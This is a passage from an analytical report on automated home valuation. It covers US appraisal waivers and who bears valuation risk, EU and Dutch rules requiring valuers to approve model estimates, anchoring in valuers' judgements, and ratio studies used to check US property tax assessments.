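| Both companies, all loans | 28% | 19% |
| Fannie Mae, all loans | 25% | 18.7% |
| Freddie Mac, all loans | 31.7% | 19.8% |
| Fannie Mae, purchases | 12.1% | 13.9% |
| Freddie Mac, purchases | 19.7% | 14.4% |

AEI attributes the fall mainly to higher interest rates, which discouraged refinancing. About half of refinancings without cash out had waivers in March, so the overall share of loans with waivers drops when there are fewer of these refinancings, even if neither company has become stricter. Fannie Mae's share for purchases rose. The overall share peaked at nearly 50% during the refinancing boom of 2021.

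The higher ceiling has increased the use of waivers. About 9% of Fannie Mae's purchase loans for between 80% and 90% of the home's value had waivers in June 2026, up from about 2% in February 2025. The variant with a data collector remains rare, at 3.4% of Fannie Mae's purchase loans.

### Who answers for the value

A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae makes contractual promises about it, known as representations and warranties. One is that the home is adequate security for the loan. If a promise turns out to be false, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back, which leaves the lender with any loss.

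A waiver removes some of these promises. Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2026) sets out which ones remain:

| Does the lender answer for this? | Ordinary waiver | Waiver with property data |
|---|---|---|
| Value and marketability | No | No |
| Physical characteristics | No | Yes |
| Eligibility of the property, including its condition | No | Yes |
| Condition after a recent disaster | Yes | Yes |

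The lender gets this release by using a valid offer. The offer must come from the final submission to the system and be no more than four months old when the borrower signs. The release doesn't apply if anyone has obtained an appraisal for the transaction. Freddie Mac also accepts the submitted value and relieves lenders of their warranties on it.

The release doesn't cover fraud, and the lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the property data it submits, except for the value. If the lender describes a two-unit house as a single home, Fannie Mae can still act against it. But if the owner honestly believed that her house was worth $300,000 and it was worth $260,000, the lender hasn't broken any promise to Fannie Mae.

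Suppose a buyer pays $300,000 for a house with a loan of $270,000, then defaults, and the house sells for $240,000. The buyer loses her $30,000 deposit, and $30,000 of the loan remains unpaid, before costs. With an ordinary waiver, the lender owes none of this shortfall. Fannie Mae has to cover it, though a mortgage insurer or investors who agreed to share its credit losses may pay part.

Fannie Mae bears the loss but states that it does not warrant the lender's estimate as the home's actual value. It also forbids lenders to tell borrowers that it has appraised the home. The buyer therefore has no valuation to rely on and no appraiser to complain about. Responsibility rests with institutions instead. Under the 2025 AVM rule, the company offering the waiver must have quality controls for the model, and the FHFA supervises the company.

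Lenders can also escape responsibility for the value when there is an appraisal. Fannie Mae's software scores each appraisal from 1 to 5 for risk, and if the score is 2.5 or lower, Fannie Mae releases the lender from its promise that the appraisal reflects market value. A licensed appraiser has still signed the figure and can face discipline over it.

### Lenders who know more than the model

Because the lender chooses whether to use a waiver, it could use local knowledge against the company buying the loan. Suppose the model supports a value of $300,000 for each of 100 houses, but 50 are really worth $285,000 and 50 are worth $315,000, so the model is right on average. A lender who can tell them apart could use waivers for the first 50 and order appraisals for the rest. Every waived loan would then be based on a value about 5% too high.

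Fannie Mae bans this and may monitor which offers each lender accepts. It also bars a lender from using a waiver once anyone has obtained an appraisal for the transaction, and Freddie Mac's *Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE)* contains a similar rule. Otherwise, a lender that received a low appraisal could ignore it and use the waiver instead.

The warranties in the table also give lenders a less welcome incentive to avoid inspecting a home. A lender that sends a data collector has to answer for the home's condition, while a lender with an ordinary waiver does not. Fannie Mae can defend this difference because only the first lender has photographs to examine. A lender that already knows of a serious problem must still order an appraisal.

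### Checks after the loan has closed

Lenders must review a portion of each month's loans, some before paying out and some after closing. For the review after closing, Fannie Mae has long let them choose either a random 10% of their loans or a statistically designed sample. Lenders must also use these reviews to monitor the work of data collectors.

Fannie Mae then checks a random sample of the loans it has bought each month, large enough to estimate the overall defect rate and to compare its biggest sellers. It adds random picks so that every lender selling it an average of ten loans a month gets at least one review. It also selects some loans deliberately, such as those that software has marked as suspicious and those that went bad soon after closing. If a loan has a serious defect, the lender may have to buy it back or pay a fee.

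These samples do little to test values accepted without an appraisal, because the checks measure whether lenders kept their promises, and the lender made no promise about those values. A reviewer can discover that a borrower overstated her income, but a value that is 15% too high is not a defect if Fannie Mae agreed to accept it. The consulting firm Milliman (2026) notes that a loan with a waiver cannot have an appraisal-related defect.

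Outsiders can't judge the accuracy of Fannie Mae's valuation model from the company's presentation to investors, which includes trends in loan defects but no error rates for the model. Fannie Mae may well check the values it accepted without an appraisal against later sales or new appraisals internally.

There is little public record of outside scrutiny. In 2018 the FHFA's inspector general considered the risk from waivers minimal because few loans were eligible, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inspector General Says GSE Appraisal Waiver Program Poses Little Risk* (2018). That reasoning no longer held in the boom of 2021, when nearly half of all loans had a waiver.

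A later audit by the FHFA's Office of Inspector General, *FHFA Did Not Document Reviews of Desktop Appraisal Reports* (2023), criticised the regulator's record-keeping on desktop appraisals. American Banker reported that the FHFA accepted the recommendations and replied that desktop appraisals made up less than 1% of the companies' loan volume. An appraiser still values the home in a desktop appraisal, so the audit is not evidence about waivers.

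### Do waived loans default more often?

A simple comparison of default rates can't show whether waiving the appraisal makes a loan riskier, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer waivers on loans that were safer to begin with. Bosshardt and Doerner, two FHFA economists, found that among loans meeting the basic criteria, waivers were more common for refinancings and for less risky borrowers. Milliman found that lenders have to buy back loans with waivers less often than other loans, and attributes this to the stricter credit standards that loans with waivers must meet.

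Fannie Mae's figures show how large the distortion could be. In June 2026, 0.47% of its loans at or below 60% of the home's current value were seriously behind on payments, compared with 1.11% of those between 80% and 90%. Suppose four-fifths of waived loans were in the first group and one-fifth in the second, and the proportions were reversed for appraised loans. About 0.60% of waived loans and 0.98% of appraised loans would then be seriously behind, even if skipping the appraisal had no effect.

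Rising prices also hide valuation errors. Fannie Mae's loans from 2020 to 2022, which include the peak years for waivers, average 48% of the homes' current value. An owner whose house was overvalued by 10% in 2021 probably now has enough equity to sell and repay the loan. Low losses on those loans are therefore weak evidence that the original valuations were right.

A better study would compare waived and appraised loans with the same recorded loan-to-value ratio, credit score, purpose, area and month. Even then, the lender may have chosen the waiver for reasons that aren't in the data. Changes in the waiver rules help because they alter who can get a waiver without altering the borrowers. Bosshardt and Doerner used one such change, when Freddie Mac aligned its criteria with Fannie Mae's around the start of the pandemic, but they studied early repayment rather than default.

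A researcher could also use the higher ceiling of 2025 by comparing all purchase loans for between 80% and 90% of the home's value before and after the change, with or without waivers. This avoids the problem of who chose a waiver. But only about 9% of these loans have waivers, so if a waiver doubled a loan's risk of default from 1% to 2%, the rate for the whole group would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The loans are also too young to have produced many defaults.

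### How much an appraisal adds to a purchase

When an appraisal is waived, the lender loses only the information the appraisal would have supplied, whatever the model misses. Appraisals for purchases seem to supply less information than one might expect. In *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (2017), Calem, Kenney and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found that about 30% of appraisals exactly matched the contract price and fewer than 10% were below it.

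American appraisers see the sale contract. If they estimated values without knowing the price, and buyers paid market value on average, roughly half the appraisals should come in below the price. Appraisers can reasonably treat an agreed price as good evidence of what a home is worth, but they also know that a low figure may stop the sale and annoy the lender who hired them. Calem and colleagues found that appraisals matched the price more often at the loan-to-value thresholds where mortgage insurance becomes more expensive, which suggests that incentives influence appraisals. They also found appraisals less informative about default risk than automated valuations.

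That is a good but incomplete argument for waivers on purchases. The same economists found that a low appraisal helps the buyer negotiate a lower price, and a buyer with a waiver loses that chance. At $550 each, 100 appraisals cost $55,000, so if a low appraisal saved a buyer $10,000, six low appraisals in 100 would be enough for buyers as a group to come out ahead. Low appraisals would probably be rarer among waived purchases than among purchases generally, because the model should have screened out some of the overpriced homes. The buyer's saving also comes at the seller's expense, so the gain is more a matter of fairness or protection than of overall cost.

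None of this applies straightforwardly to refinancings, because they have no contract price and the value being checked may be the owner's guess.

### The appraisers' objections

Appraisers have opposed waivers from the start. About three dozen of their trade groups lobbied against waivers in 2017, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Appraisal Groups Tell Congress to Make GSEs Do Away With Waivers* (2017). They argued that purchases carried more risk because less was known about the property, and that record house prices made it a bad time to relax appraisal requirements. Chappell (2018) reported in *Treasury Gives Blessing to GSE Appraisal Waivers, More* that the US Treasury acknowledged the industry's concerns that year but supported waivers.

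The companies reply that waivers save money and time, and Fannie Mae adds that less contact between appraisers and homeowners makes valuations more objective. Fannie Mae estimates that borrowers have saved $3 billion since 2018. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae's $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) points out that this figure appears to be 5.34 million loans multiplied by an average fee of about $550. Fannie Mae does not disclose whether it deducted the cost of data collectors. The institute also objects that much of the saving probably came from low-risk refinancings, so the estimate does little to show whether waivers are suitable for purchases with small deposits.

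The institute wants Fannie Mae to break the savings down by year, loan purpose, loan-to-value ratio and type of valuation. The request is reasonable, even though the institute represents people who lose a fee each time a lender uses a waiver. Default and valuation-error rates, broken down the same way, would be even more useful.

Waivers can also leave the model relying on outdated information. It normally needs an earlier appraisal of the house, and an ordinary waiver doesn't update that record. If the owner of a house last appraised in 2018 refinances twice with waivers, the model may still be relying on the condition of the kitchen and roof in 2018. Fannie Mae's database won't run out of new information soon, because it receives thousands of appraisals every day as well as observations from data collectors, but its records will age fastest for the houses that get waivers most often.

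Lenders may also come to need waivers because appraisers are scarce. A new format for appraisal reports became compulsory on 2 November 2026. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that lenders were relying on waivers to avoid delays and higher fees as the ageing appraisal profession shrank. This shortage doesn't make the model's test of the value more reliable.

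## European bank rules and the Dutch desktop valuation: a valuer approves each figure

European bank rules require a valuer to answer for the value of a home that secures a new loan, even if a model calculated the figure, whereas no valuer considers the home when Fannie Mae waives an appraisal. Once the loan is on the bank's books, the bank may use a model alone to monitor the value, and a valuer is needed again only when something seems to have gone wrong.

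The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the European Union, issues guidelines on how banks should grant and monitor loans. The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) is directly binding law that determines whether a bank can count a home as security when it calculates how much capital it must hold.

### Valuing a home from the desk

The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) have applied to new loans since 30 June 2021. They are weaker than law, but banks and their supervisors must make every effort to comply with them. Paragraph 209 ordinarily requires a valuer to inspect the property in person, inside and out.

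Paragraph 210 makes an exception for homes in well-developed, mature property markets. There, a valuer may work from a desk with the support of an "advanced statistical model". Open Risk Manual's *Valuation of Immovable Property Collateral*, which reproduces this part of the guidelines, shows how much the exception still asks of the valuer:

- The valuer should understand all the inputs and assumptions the model considers.
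- The model must supply a confidence measure and other relevant information about the property.
- The valuer should assess, review and approve the value that the model proposes.
- If the confidence measure is poor, or something about the property raises doubts, the valuer should choose another method.

The valuer also "remains responsible for the valuation". The model's value is only a proposal until the valuer approves it, much as under the IVS and the Red Book.

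If the model estimates the value of the same 100 m² terraced house at €300,000 with a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 6%, and the records look right, the valuer can approve the figure without visiting. If the FSD is 18%, somebody should probably visit. The EBA doesn't set a threshold, so one bank might send a valuer out at 10% and another at 15%.

Under the paragraphs that follow, the bank keeps a list of accepted valuers, and each valuation ends in a report covering the method, the main assumptions and the property, including its "age and state of preservation". A desktop valuer has to rely on records or photographs for the property's age and state of preservation, or state an assumption.

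Paragraph 214 then requires the bank to review the valuation critically. How much work this means is disputed. vdp, the association of German Pfandbrief banks, which fund mortgages by issuing covered bonds, argues in its position paper *EBA Guidelines on Loan Origination & Monitoring* (2023) that the paragraph cannot require any new layer of checks. A joint paper by the European AVM Alliance and the mortgage lenders' federation reports that lenders in Ireland run AVMs over the work of outside valuers to satisfy the same paragraph. Both sides have a financial interest in their reading, since German banks would like to avoid extra costs and AVM vendors would like to sell extra checks. The text seems to require at least that someone at the bank read the report and consider whether the comparable sales make sense.

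German banks often make lending decisions using an indicative value and get the full valuation later. The vdp reads the guidelines as requiring only that the full valuation has begun when the bank lends. This is convenient for banks, but it weakens the valuer's check. If the valuer concludes a fortnight later that the house is worth €270,000, the bank may already have lent against €300,000.

### The bank answers for the model

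Open Risk Manual's *Statistical Models for Valuation* lists the four conditions that section 7.4 of the guidelines sets for models. A model must be specific to the property and its location, down to a level such as the postcode. It must be valid and accurate, with regular back-testing against actual transaction prices. It must rest on a large, representative sample of observed transactions. Its data must be up to date and of high quality.

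The bank must also have written criteria for using models, which take account of each model's track record and uncertainty. It should understand each model's method, input data and assumptions, even if it bought the model.

The bank is "ultimately responsible for the appropriateness and performance of the models", while the valuer is responsible for each valuation made with one. If a model values every new-build flat in a city 15% too high, the bank should have caught the error in testing. The valuer is responsible for accounting for details of a particular flat, such as a nightclub below it, even when the model is sound. In practice these responsibilities overlap, because a valuer who approves thirty new-build flats in a month ought to notice that the proposed values are consistently too high.

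The condition about transaction prices is hard to meet where prices are unreliable or secret. The European AVM Alliance reports that in Greece, testers use surveyors' valuations as the benchmark because they lack good sale data. A model tested that way will look accurate if it reproduces the surveyors' mistakes.

### What a model may do alone

The revised CRR, which has applied since 1 January 2025, moved the conditions for models from guidelines into law. The relevant articles are Article 229, on how a bank values a property, and Article 208, on how it monitors that value afterwards.

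| Task | Can a model do it alone? | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing a home that secures a new loan | No, an independent valuer must appraise it | 229(1) |
| Monitoring values, at least every three years for homes and every year for commercial property | Yes | 208(3) and (3a) |
| Finding the properties that need revaluation | Yes | 208(3a) |
| Reviewing a valuation when the property may have lost value materially relative to the market | No | 208(3)(b) |
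| Reviewing valuations every three years for loans above €3 million or 5% of the bank's own funds | No | 208(3)(b) |

According to the IVSC's summary, an independent valuer with the necessary qualifications, ability and experience must appraise the property for a new loan, separately from the bank's selling, processing and approval of the loan.

A bank that ignored this would need more capital, though its loan would not necessarily be illegal. Under the standard calculation, a €165,000 loan to an ordinary borrower on a €300,000 home carries a risk weight of 20%, so at the basic 8% requirement the bank needs €2,640 of capital. If the home doesn't count as security, the weight is normally 75% and the requirement rises to €9,900. Few banks would accept that increase to save the cost of a desktop valuation.

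The conditions for monitoring closely resemble those in section 7.4. The European AVM Alliance's *General Principles for Comparables Based AVMs to arrive at the Property Value* lists them and adds that the developers must work independently of the credit decision and that someone independent must validate the model's estimates. The bank is again ultimately responsible for the model, but nobody has to look at individual figures.

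So a bank with 20,000 mortgages can run a model on all of them, and if the model flags 300 homes whose values seem to have dropped, valuers need to review only those 300. This saves valuers time, but they review a home only if the model or other information that reaches the bank flags it.

The valuer's review can also be fairly light. The vdp argues that revaluation does not require a new report, and cites a 2008 statement by the German supervisor BaFin. At a minimum, a qualified person who is not involved in processing the loan must check whether the assumptions behind the original valuation still hold, and document the check. Someone must determine the value again only if those assumptions no longer hold. Under paragraph 225 of the guidelines, a model can support a revaluation but cannot be the only means of carrying it out.

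### A ceiling set by figures that nobody reviewed

The revised Article 229 also changed what the valuer must estimate. Banks used to rely on market value or, in some countries, on a more cautious long-term figure called the mortgage lending value. They now need a "property value", which leaves out any expectation that prices will rise, allows for the possibility that today's price is unsustainably high, and normally can't exceed market value.

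Better Regulation's *Article 495f Transitional arrangements for property revaluation requirements* shows that banks can keep the old valuation basis for loans granted before 2025 until the value is due for review or until the end of 2027, whichever comes first.

When a bank revalues a home, the new figure cannot exceed the higher of the home's average measured value over the last six years and its value when the bank made the loan. The average needs at least three measurements, taken at equal intervals. Suppose a house was worth €300,000 when the bank made the loan, and the bank has since measured its value at €310,000, €330,000 and €350,000. The limit is the average, €330,000, even if the house would now sell for €360,000. The new figure can exceed the limit if the owner has made improvements that clearly raise the home's value, such as better insulation.

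The European AVM Alliance proposes to take those readings from its members' models. The law seems to permit this, since a model may monitor values without a valuer. But the result is slightly odd, because a valuer has to answer for the revaluation while three figures that no valuer has looked at set its upper limit. If the model's values have been 10% too high for six years, the limit will be too high as well, and only the valuer's own judgement will keep the revaluation down.

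The Alliance goes further and argues that its comparables-based models can produce property values that comply fully with both articles. Its principles explain how to turn a market value into a property value, and the arithmetic looks sound. But an independent valuer is a separate requirement, and the principles don't show that a model can replace one.

### Can a model be the "independent valuer"?

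A consultancy firm put this question to the EBA in 2017. A bank wanted to value properties with a statistical model, only where there were plenty of data, and to have an independent valuer verify the model's results periodically. EBA's *Valuation of immovable property performed by statistical model* records three versions of the question:

1. Can the model itself count as the independent valuer if another independent valuer verifies its outcomes from time to time?
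2. Can the bank use the model's figure before a credit decision, with the same periodic verification, and no valuer confirming each figure?
3. Can it do so if a valuer confirms or corrects each figure after the credit decision?

This is close to the arrangement RICS allows for high-volume outputs. The EBA rejected it, pointing out that the CRR mentions statistical models only for monitoring values and for finding properties that need revaluation. Where the law requires a valuer to review a valuation, a model cannot be the only means of review, and "the same applies to Article 229(1)", which covers the valuation itself.

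That rules out the first two versions, because checking a sample of the model's work does not make the model a valuer, however good the results are. The third version is harder to judge, because a valuer does eventually consider every home and the EBA's short answer doesn't address it separately. But only the model would have valued the home by the time of the credit decision. To defend the arrangement, a bank would need something like the German reading, which requires only that the valuation be under way by then.

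The answer predates the 2025 rules. The EBA reviewed it in March 2021, found it still relevant, and still listed it under Article 229 in its online rulebook in December 2025. The reasoning also still applies, because the revised text keeps the same two uses for models and still requires an independent valuer for the valuation. A bank would therefore be unwise to treat the answer as obsolete.

A bank later asked the EBA who counts as a valuer, and whether owners could take the photographs themselves. In the bank's country, estate agencies sent uncertified assistants to inspect homes. EBA's *Real estate inspection for real estate valuation* (2022) states that a valuation based only on photographs doesn't count as a full visit. Valuers can otherwise organise the work as they like if they meet the legal requirements, and "the valuer must remain responsible for the valuation". The EBA did not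 say outright whether an assistant may inspect the home. Since it prescribes no process and holds the valuer responsible, a valuer could probably delegate the inspection, at some personal risk.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Its list of these includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but not systems that value property, so the requirement appears not to apply to an AVM that only values homes. If a bank builds an AVM into an automated credit-scoring system, however, the requirement could apply to the whole system.

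### Approve or reject: the Dutch system

Much of Dutch home lending relies on paragraph 210, with a valuer approving or rejecting each figure the model produces. Dutch law allows a home loan to be based on such a hybrid valuation if the loan is no more than 90% of the property's value. The valuers' professional association has its own rules for these valuations, and a valuer on the Dutch professional register, the NRVT, can face disciplinary proceedings.

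For the terraced house, the valuer approves the model's figure of €300,000, and the bank can then lend up to €270,000. A buyer who needs more has to pay for a full valuation with a visit. Many first-time buyers will need more, since Dutch borrowers can generally borrow the whole value of a home. Desktop valuations suit people moving up the market or increasing an existing loan, and owners whose home has risen in value enough to qualify them for a lower interest rate.

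The 90% limit takes no account of how good the estimate is. In 2025 the European AVM Alliance reported that a coming revision of the Dutch rules would link the maximum loan to the certainty of the valuation, without raising the limit above 90%. That would make sense. If the errors follow a bell curve and the aim is to keep the chance that the home is worth less than the loan to one in ten, the limits for a €300,000 estimate would look like this:

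| FSD | Loan that meets the one-in-ten target | After the 90% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about €281,000 | €270,000 |
| 10% | about €262,000 | €262,000 |
| 15% | about €242,000 | €242,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, not the Dutch government's. They also assume that the valuer's approval removes none of the model's errors, an assumption that would need to be tested.

Dutch lenders that aren't banks can use a model's figure without a valuer, so the same house may get a different level of scrutiny depending on where the owner applies. In 2025 Dutch lenders accepted only one hybrid valuation product. A single product is easier to supervise, but a fault in its model would affect every lender that uses it, and there is no rival product in use to compare its figures with.

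The Netherlands also uses models to check valuers. Since 2010, every surveyor's valuation submitted with an application for a government-guaranteed mortgage has been compared with an AVM's estimate, to control quality and detect fraud. This is a real check if the surveyor reached the figure independently. It would be nearly useless for a hybrid valuation, because the figure being checked would already come largely from the model.

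### What a rejection rate would show

The European AVM Alliance calls Dutch desktop valuations highly reliable and objective, and credits the country's very complete property data. But its joint paper gives neither the time a valuer spends on each figure nor the share of figures that valuers reject. Both matter. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, a valuer can get through 15 proposals at half an hour each, or 150 at three minutes each. At the faster rate, it's hard to see how the valuer could look at much more than the address, the confidence score and a photograph.

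Even a published rejection rate would need careful reading. Imagine 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are badly wrong, and two groups of valuers who each reject 50:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad figures rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Good figures rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Bad figures approved | 10 | 45 |

Both groups reject 5% of the proposals. Group A removes four-fifths of the bad figures. Group B catches about twice as many as picking 50 proposals at random, which would catch two or three on average. To tell the groups apart, a supervisor could order full valuations of some approved homes and some rejected ones. A cheaper test is to slip a few deliberately wrong proposals into the valuers' queue and count how many they approve.

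Incentives could also distort the rate. Under paragraph 232 of the guidelines, banks should avoid linking a valuer's pay to the result in a way that creates a conflict of interest. The vdp reads this mainly as a ban on paying more for a higher value, but in an approve-or-reject system the fee can also influence the decision. A valuer who is paid only for approvals has an incentive to approve, and one who gets the better-paid full visit after a rejection has an incentive to reject. A flat fee for each decision, whatever the outcome, avoids both problems.

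Paragraph 235 requires banks to change valuers after a set number of consecutive valuations of the same property. The German association puts the number at two and doesn't count desktop updates. Rotation gives the bank a new valuer's judgment, but if each valuer starts from the same model's figure, they can all repeat the model's mistake.

### Does seeing the figure spoil the check?

A valuer who approves a proposal sees the model's number before forming a view, which pulls that view towards the number. Psychologists call this anchoring, and one of the best-known experiments on it involved property.

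Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, took business students and local estate agents to see a house in Tucson, Arizona, gave them all the same thick packet of information except for the asking price, and asked them what the house was worth. Professional appraisers had valued it at $74,900. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued it at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. An $18,000 difference in asking price moved the agents' valuations by about $7,400, or 41% of the difference. For a second, more expensive house, asking prices of $119,900 and $149,900 produced average valuations of $114,204 and $128,754, a shift of 49% of the difference in asking price. Few of the agents said that the asking price had been among their main considerations.

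If valuers approving model figures behaved the same way, the effect on approvals could be large. Suppose a valuer would have put the terraced house at €270,000 without seeing the model's figure, and rejects any proposal more than 10% above their own. The model's €300,000 is 11% higher, so the valuer should reject it. But if seeing the proposal moves the valuer's opinion 45% of the way towards it, to €283,500, the proposal is only about 6% higher and the valuer approves it.

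Those percentages may not hold for Dutch valuers, because the study was small, with fewer than 100 agents across the two houses, and estate agents are not valuers. Two experiments with American appraisers are more relevant. Diaz (1997) gave some appraisers another expert's earlier opinion of value and found no sign that it swayed them when they worked in an area they knew. Diaz and Hansz (1997) ran a similar test in an area the appraisers did not know, and there the earlier opinion did pull their values towards it. These studies were also small, but the pattern is plausible. A desktop valuer can easily end up approving values for houses in towns they have never seen, so a bank would do well to send each proposal to a local valuer.

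A better defence of the Dutch system is that valuers can be right to move towards the model's figure. The researchers in the Tucson experiment made up the asking price, but an AVM's estimate contains real information. If the valuer and the model are both unbiased, make independent errors and are each typically off by 10%, the most accurate estimate is halfway between their figures and will typically be off by only about 7%.

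That is a strong argument about accuracy, but approval is also supposed to catch the model's bad figures, and independence matters more for that. The valuer who has moved to €283,500 may well have a better estimate in a typical case, but the habit of adjusting toward the model's figure makes it harder to spot when the model has treated an 88 m² house as 100 m².

A bank can get some of both by having the valuer write down a figure, or at least a range, before opening the model's proposal. This takes longer because the valuer must look at comparable sales every time, which removes part of the saving that made the desktop valuation attractive. Doing it for a small random sample of cases would at least show how much valuers change their figures after seeing the proposal.

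### How other countries divide the work

Denmark comes closest to the Dutch arrangement. Mortgages funded by covered bonds generally require an inspection, but the Danish financial supervisor can exempt a mortgage bank that has developed a statistically sound model. The exemption covers only owner-occupied, year-round homes, and a valuer must critically assess each value before the bank approves it. The banks build their own models because Denmark has no commercial AVM vendor. They must also count how often valuers override the model and use this count when they validate it. A valuer's objection to one value can therefore improve the model for other homes. If valuers only approved or rejected values, this would happen only if somebody collected their reasons.

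Hungary relies on tight limits instead. It allows statistical valuation only for finished flats no larger than 150 m², in or around Budapest or in another major city, where there are enough sales and registered prices differ by no more than 30%. The new loan and any existing charges together can't exceed 60% of the mortgage lending value. A flat valued at €300,000 can therefore carry at most €180,000 of debt, and the model would have to be 67% too high before the debt exceeded the flat's worth. The European AVM Alliance lists Hungary among the countries where a model can be the sole or primary valuation for a new mortgage. It is not obvious how that fits with the EBA's answer to the consultancy firm, unless a valuer is involved somewhere in the bank's procedure.

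Swedish banks have moved towards the EBA's position. They have used models since the early 1990s, sometimes for new loans. Most used to rely on a model alone but now add a desktop valuation in most cases. Norwegian banks report a slight increase in second opinions and physical valuations since the guidelines came out.

In Spain, a new mortgage requires a full individual valuation with a site visit, so a desktop valuation is not enough. For non-performing loans and repossessed property, however, Spanish accounting rules require banks to use advanced AVMs when they calculate their annual provisions for losses. Each time, the Bank of Spain requires a comparison with individual surveyors' valuations to test how accurate the model is on that portfolio. This is close to sampling-based assurance, though the joint paper gives no minimum number of valuations for the comparison. The difference in treatment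 is reasonable because provisions depend mainly on the total across the portfolio.

In Ireland, an accredited valuer has to sign off each valuation for a new mortgage, either from the desk or after a visit. For existing loans, lenders can use a model to value all the properties and then compare each confidence score with the risks of the property and the market. Doubtful cases go to an analyst, a desktop valuation or a physical inspection. How well this works depends on how accurate the confidence scores are, because a badly wrong valuation with a high score never reaches a person.

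The United Kingdom, now outside the EU, lets lenders rely on a model alone for some new loans. British lenders have used models instead of physical valuations for remortgages since the mid-2000s and for some purchases since about 2014. The lender must have clearly defined policies, and one person at the lender acts as the independent authority on valuation and property risk. That person oversees when the lender may rely on a model, but need not have seen the terraced house or its €300,000 estimate.

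British lenders have usually tested their models against surveyors' valuations. Sale prices can be six months old by the time they are available, and because they are public, a lender can't easily keep them from the model's vendor during a blind test. Lenders therefore partly depend on the surveyors whom the models replace. If models take over most remortgages, lenders will have fewer new surveyors' valuations to test them against, unless they keep paying for some that they don't need for the loan itself.

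## Property tax assessment in the United States: ratio studies as a check on mass valuation

American tax assessors value the property in a whole town or county at once, whereas European banks need a valuer to approve the value of each home that secures a new loan. The assessors then compare some of their values with sale prices to check how accurate they are. They worked this way with cost tables long before they had machine learning. Their profession has published pass marks for the comparison, which neither RICS nor the American mortgage rule provides.

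One official is responsible for the assessment roll, the list of taxable properties and their values. According to the Utah State Tax Commission's *Standard 6 Real Property Valuation* (2023), the county assessor must assess all property in the county, except property that the state assesses by law, and update the values every year. In Texas, a chief appraiser runs each appraisal district. Voters in Cook County, Illinois, elect an assessor whose office values nearly 1.9 million parcels in and around Chicago.

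Where state law applies USPAP to assessors, someone must also sign a certification for the mass appraisal as a whole. The signer must state whether they inspected the properties, and may state that they did not.

Reviewing every property was never practical. The Erath County Appraisal District's *2024 Mass Appraisal Report* (2024) lists six appraisal staff for 82,823 parcels in Texas, of which 19,498 are residential. Spending half an hour at a desk on each residential parcel would take each of the six about 1,600 hours, which is most of a working year and doesn't include farms or shops. Cook County's office has 256 employees and reassessed nearly 900,000 parcels in Chicago in 2024. Half an hour on each of those would have taken about 250 people the whole year.

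Property tax depends less on the accuracy of each value than a mortgage does. A town decides how much to raise and divides the total among owners in proportion to their assessed values. If the assessor values every home 10% too high, the tax rate falls and the bills stay roughly the same. Owners pay too much when the assessor values their home at a higher percentage of its worth than other homes, which can be detected fairly well with statistics on many homes. An owner who thinks a value is wrong can appeal, so individual review happens mostly on request.

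### The ratio study

A ratio study divides each property's assessed value by its sale price and examines the pattern in the resulting ratios. Most American studies follow a standard written by the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the assessors' professional body, which is voluntary unless a state adopts it. The last approved edition is IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013). A complete rewrite is under way, and its second draft, IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), came out in May. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that a third draft was still to come in July. Lucas and Wood (2026) explain in *DLGF Update* that Indiana's tax department still refers assessors to the 2013 edition for adjusting older sale prices.

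Three statistics do most of the work:

median ratio = the middle ratio when all of them are in order

coefficient of dispersion (COD) = 100 × (average distance of the ratios from the median) ÷ median

price-related differential (PRD) = (plain average of the ratios) ÷ (total assessed value ÷ total sale price)

| Measure | What it tests | Accepted range for homes |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | Whether values are too high or too low overall | 0.90 to 1.10 |
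| COD | How unevenly the assessor values similar homes | 5 to 15, or 4 to 10 for newer or very similar homes and 10 to 20 for rural ones |
| PRD | Whether cheap and expensive homes get the same treatment | 0.98 to 1.03 |

These ranges come from the 2026 draft. One of its tables mistakenly puts the weighted average in the numerator of the PRD, but the draft's worked example uses the formula above.

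Suppose five homes sell in a small town:

| Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $400,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| $400,000 | $360,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The median ratio is 1.00, which is the target. The distances add up to 0.60, so the average distance is 0.12 and the COD is 12, within the range. An assessor who checked only these two measures could report good results.

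The plain average of the ratios is also 1.00. But the assessed values add up to $1,400,000 and the prices to $1,500,000, a ratio of 0.933. The PRD is 1.00 ÷ 0.933, or about 1.07, well above 1.03. Assessors call this pattern regressive because owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's price.

If the town needs $28,000 from these five owners, the tax rate is 2% of assessed value. The owner of the $100,000 home pays $2,400 and the owner of the $500,000 home pays $8,000. If every home were assessed at its sale price, they would pay about $1,867 and $9,333. The owner of the cheapest home therefore pays nearly 30% too much, even though the town passes the first two tests.

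The COD does not reflect this pattern because its calculation does not depend on which homes have which ratios. If the same five ratios were assigned in reverse order, with the $500,000 home at 1.20 and the $100,000 home at 0.80, the median and the COD would stay the same, but the PRD would be 0.94.

### Trouble with the price-related differential

The price-related differential (PRD) has a slight upward bias. Suppose two identical houses are each worth $300,000 and assessed at that amount, but by chance one sells for $330,000 and the other for $270,000. Their ratios are 0.91 and 1.11, so the assessor appears to have undervalued the more expensive house. The PRD is 1.01 even though both assessments were perfect. Santa Fe County's *Statistical Data* page mentions this bias, which helps explain why the accepted range extends further above 1.00 than below. The bias can't plausibly explain a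 PRD of 1.07 in a large sample of ordinary sales.

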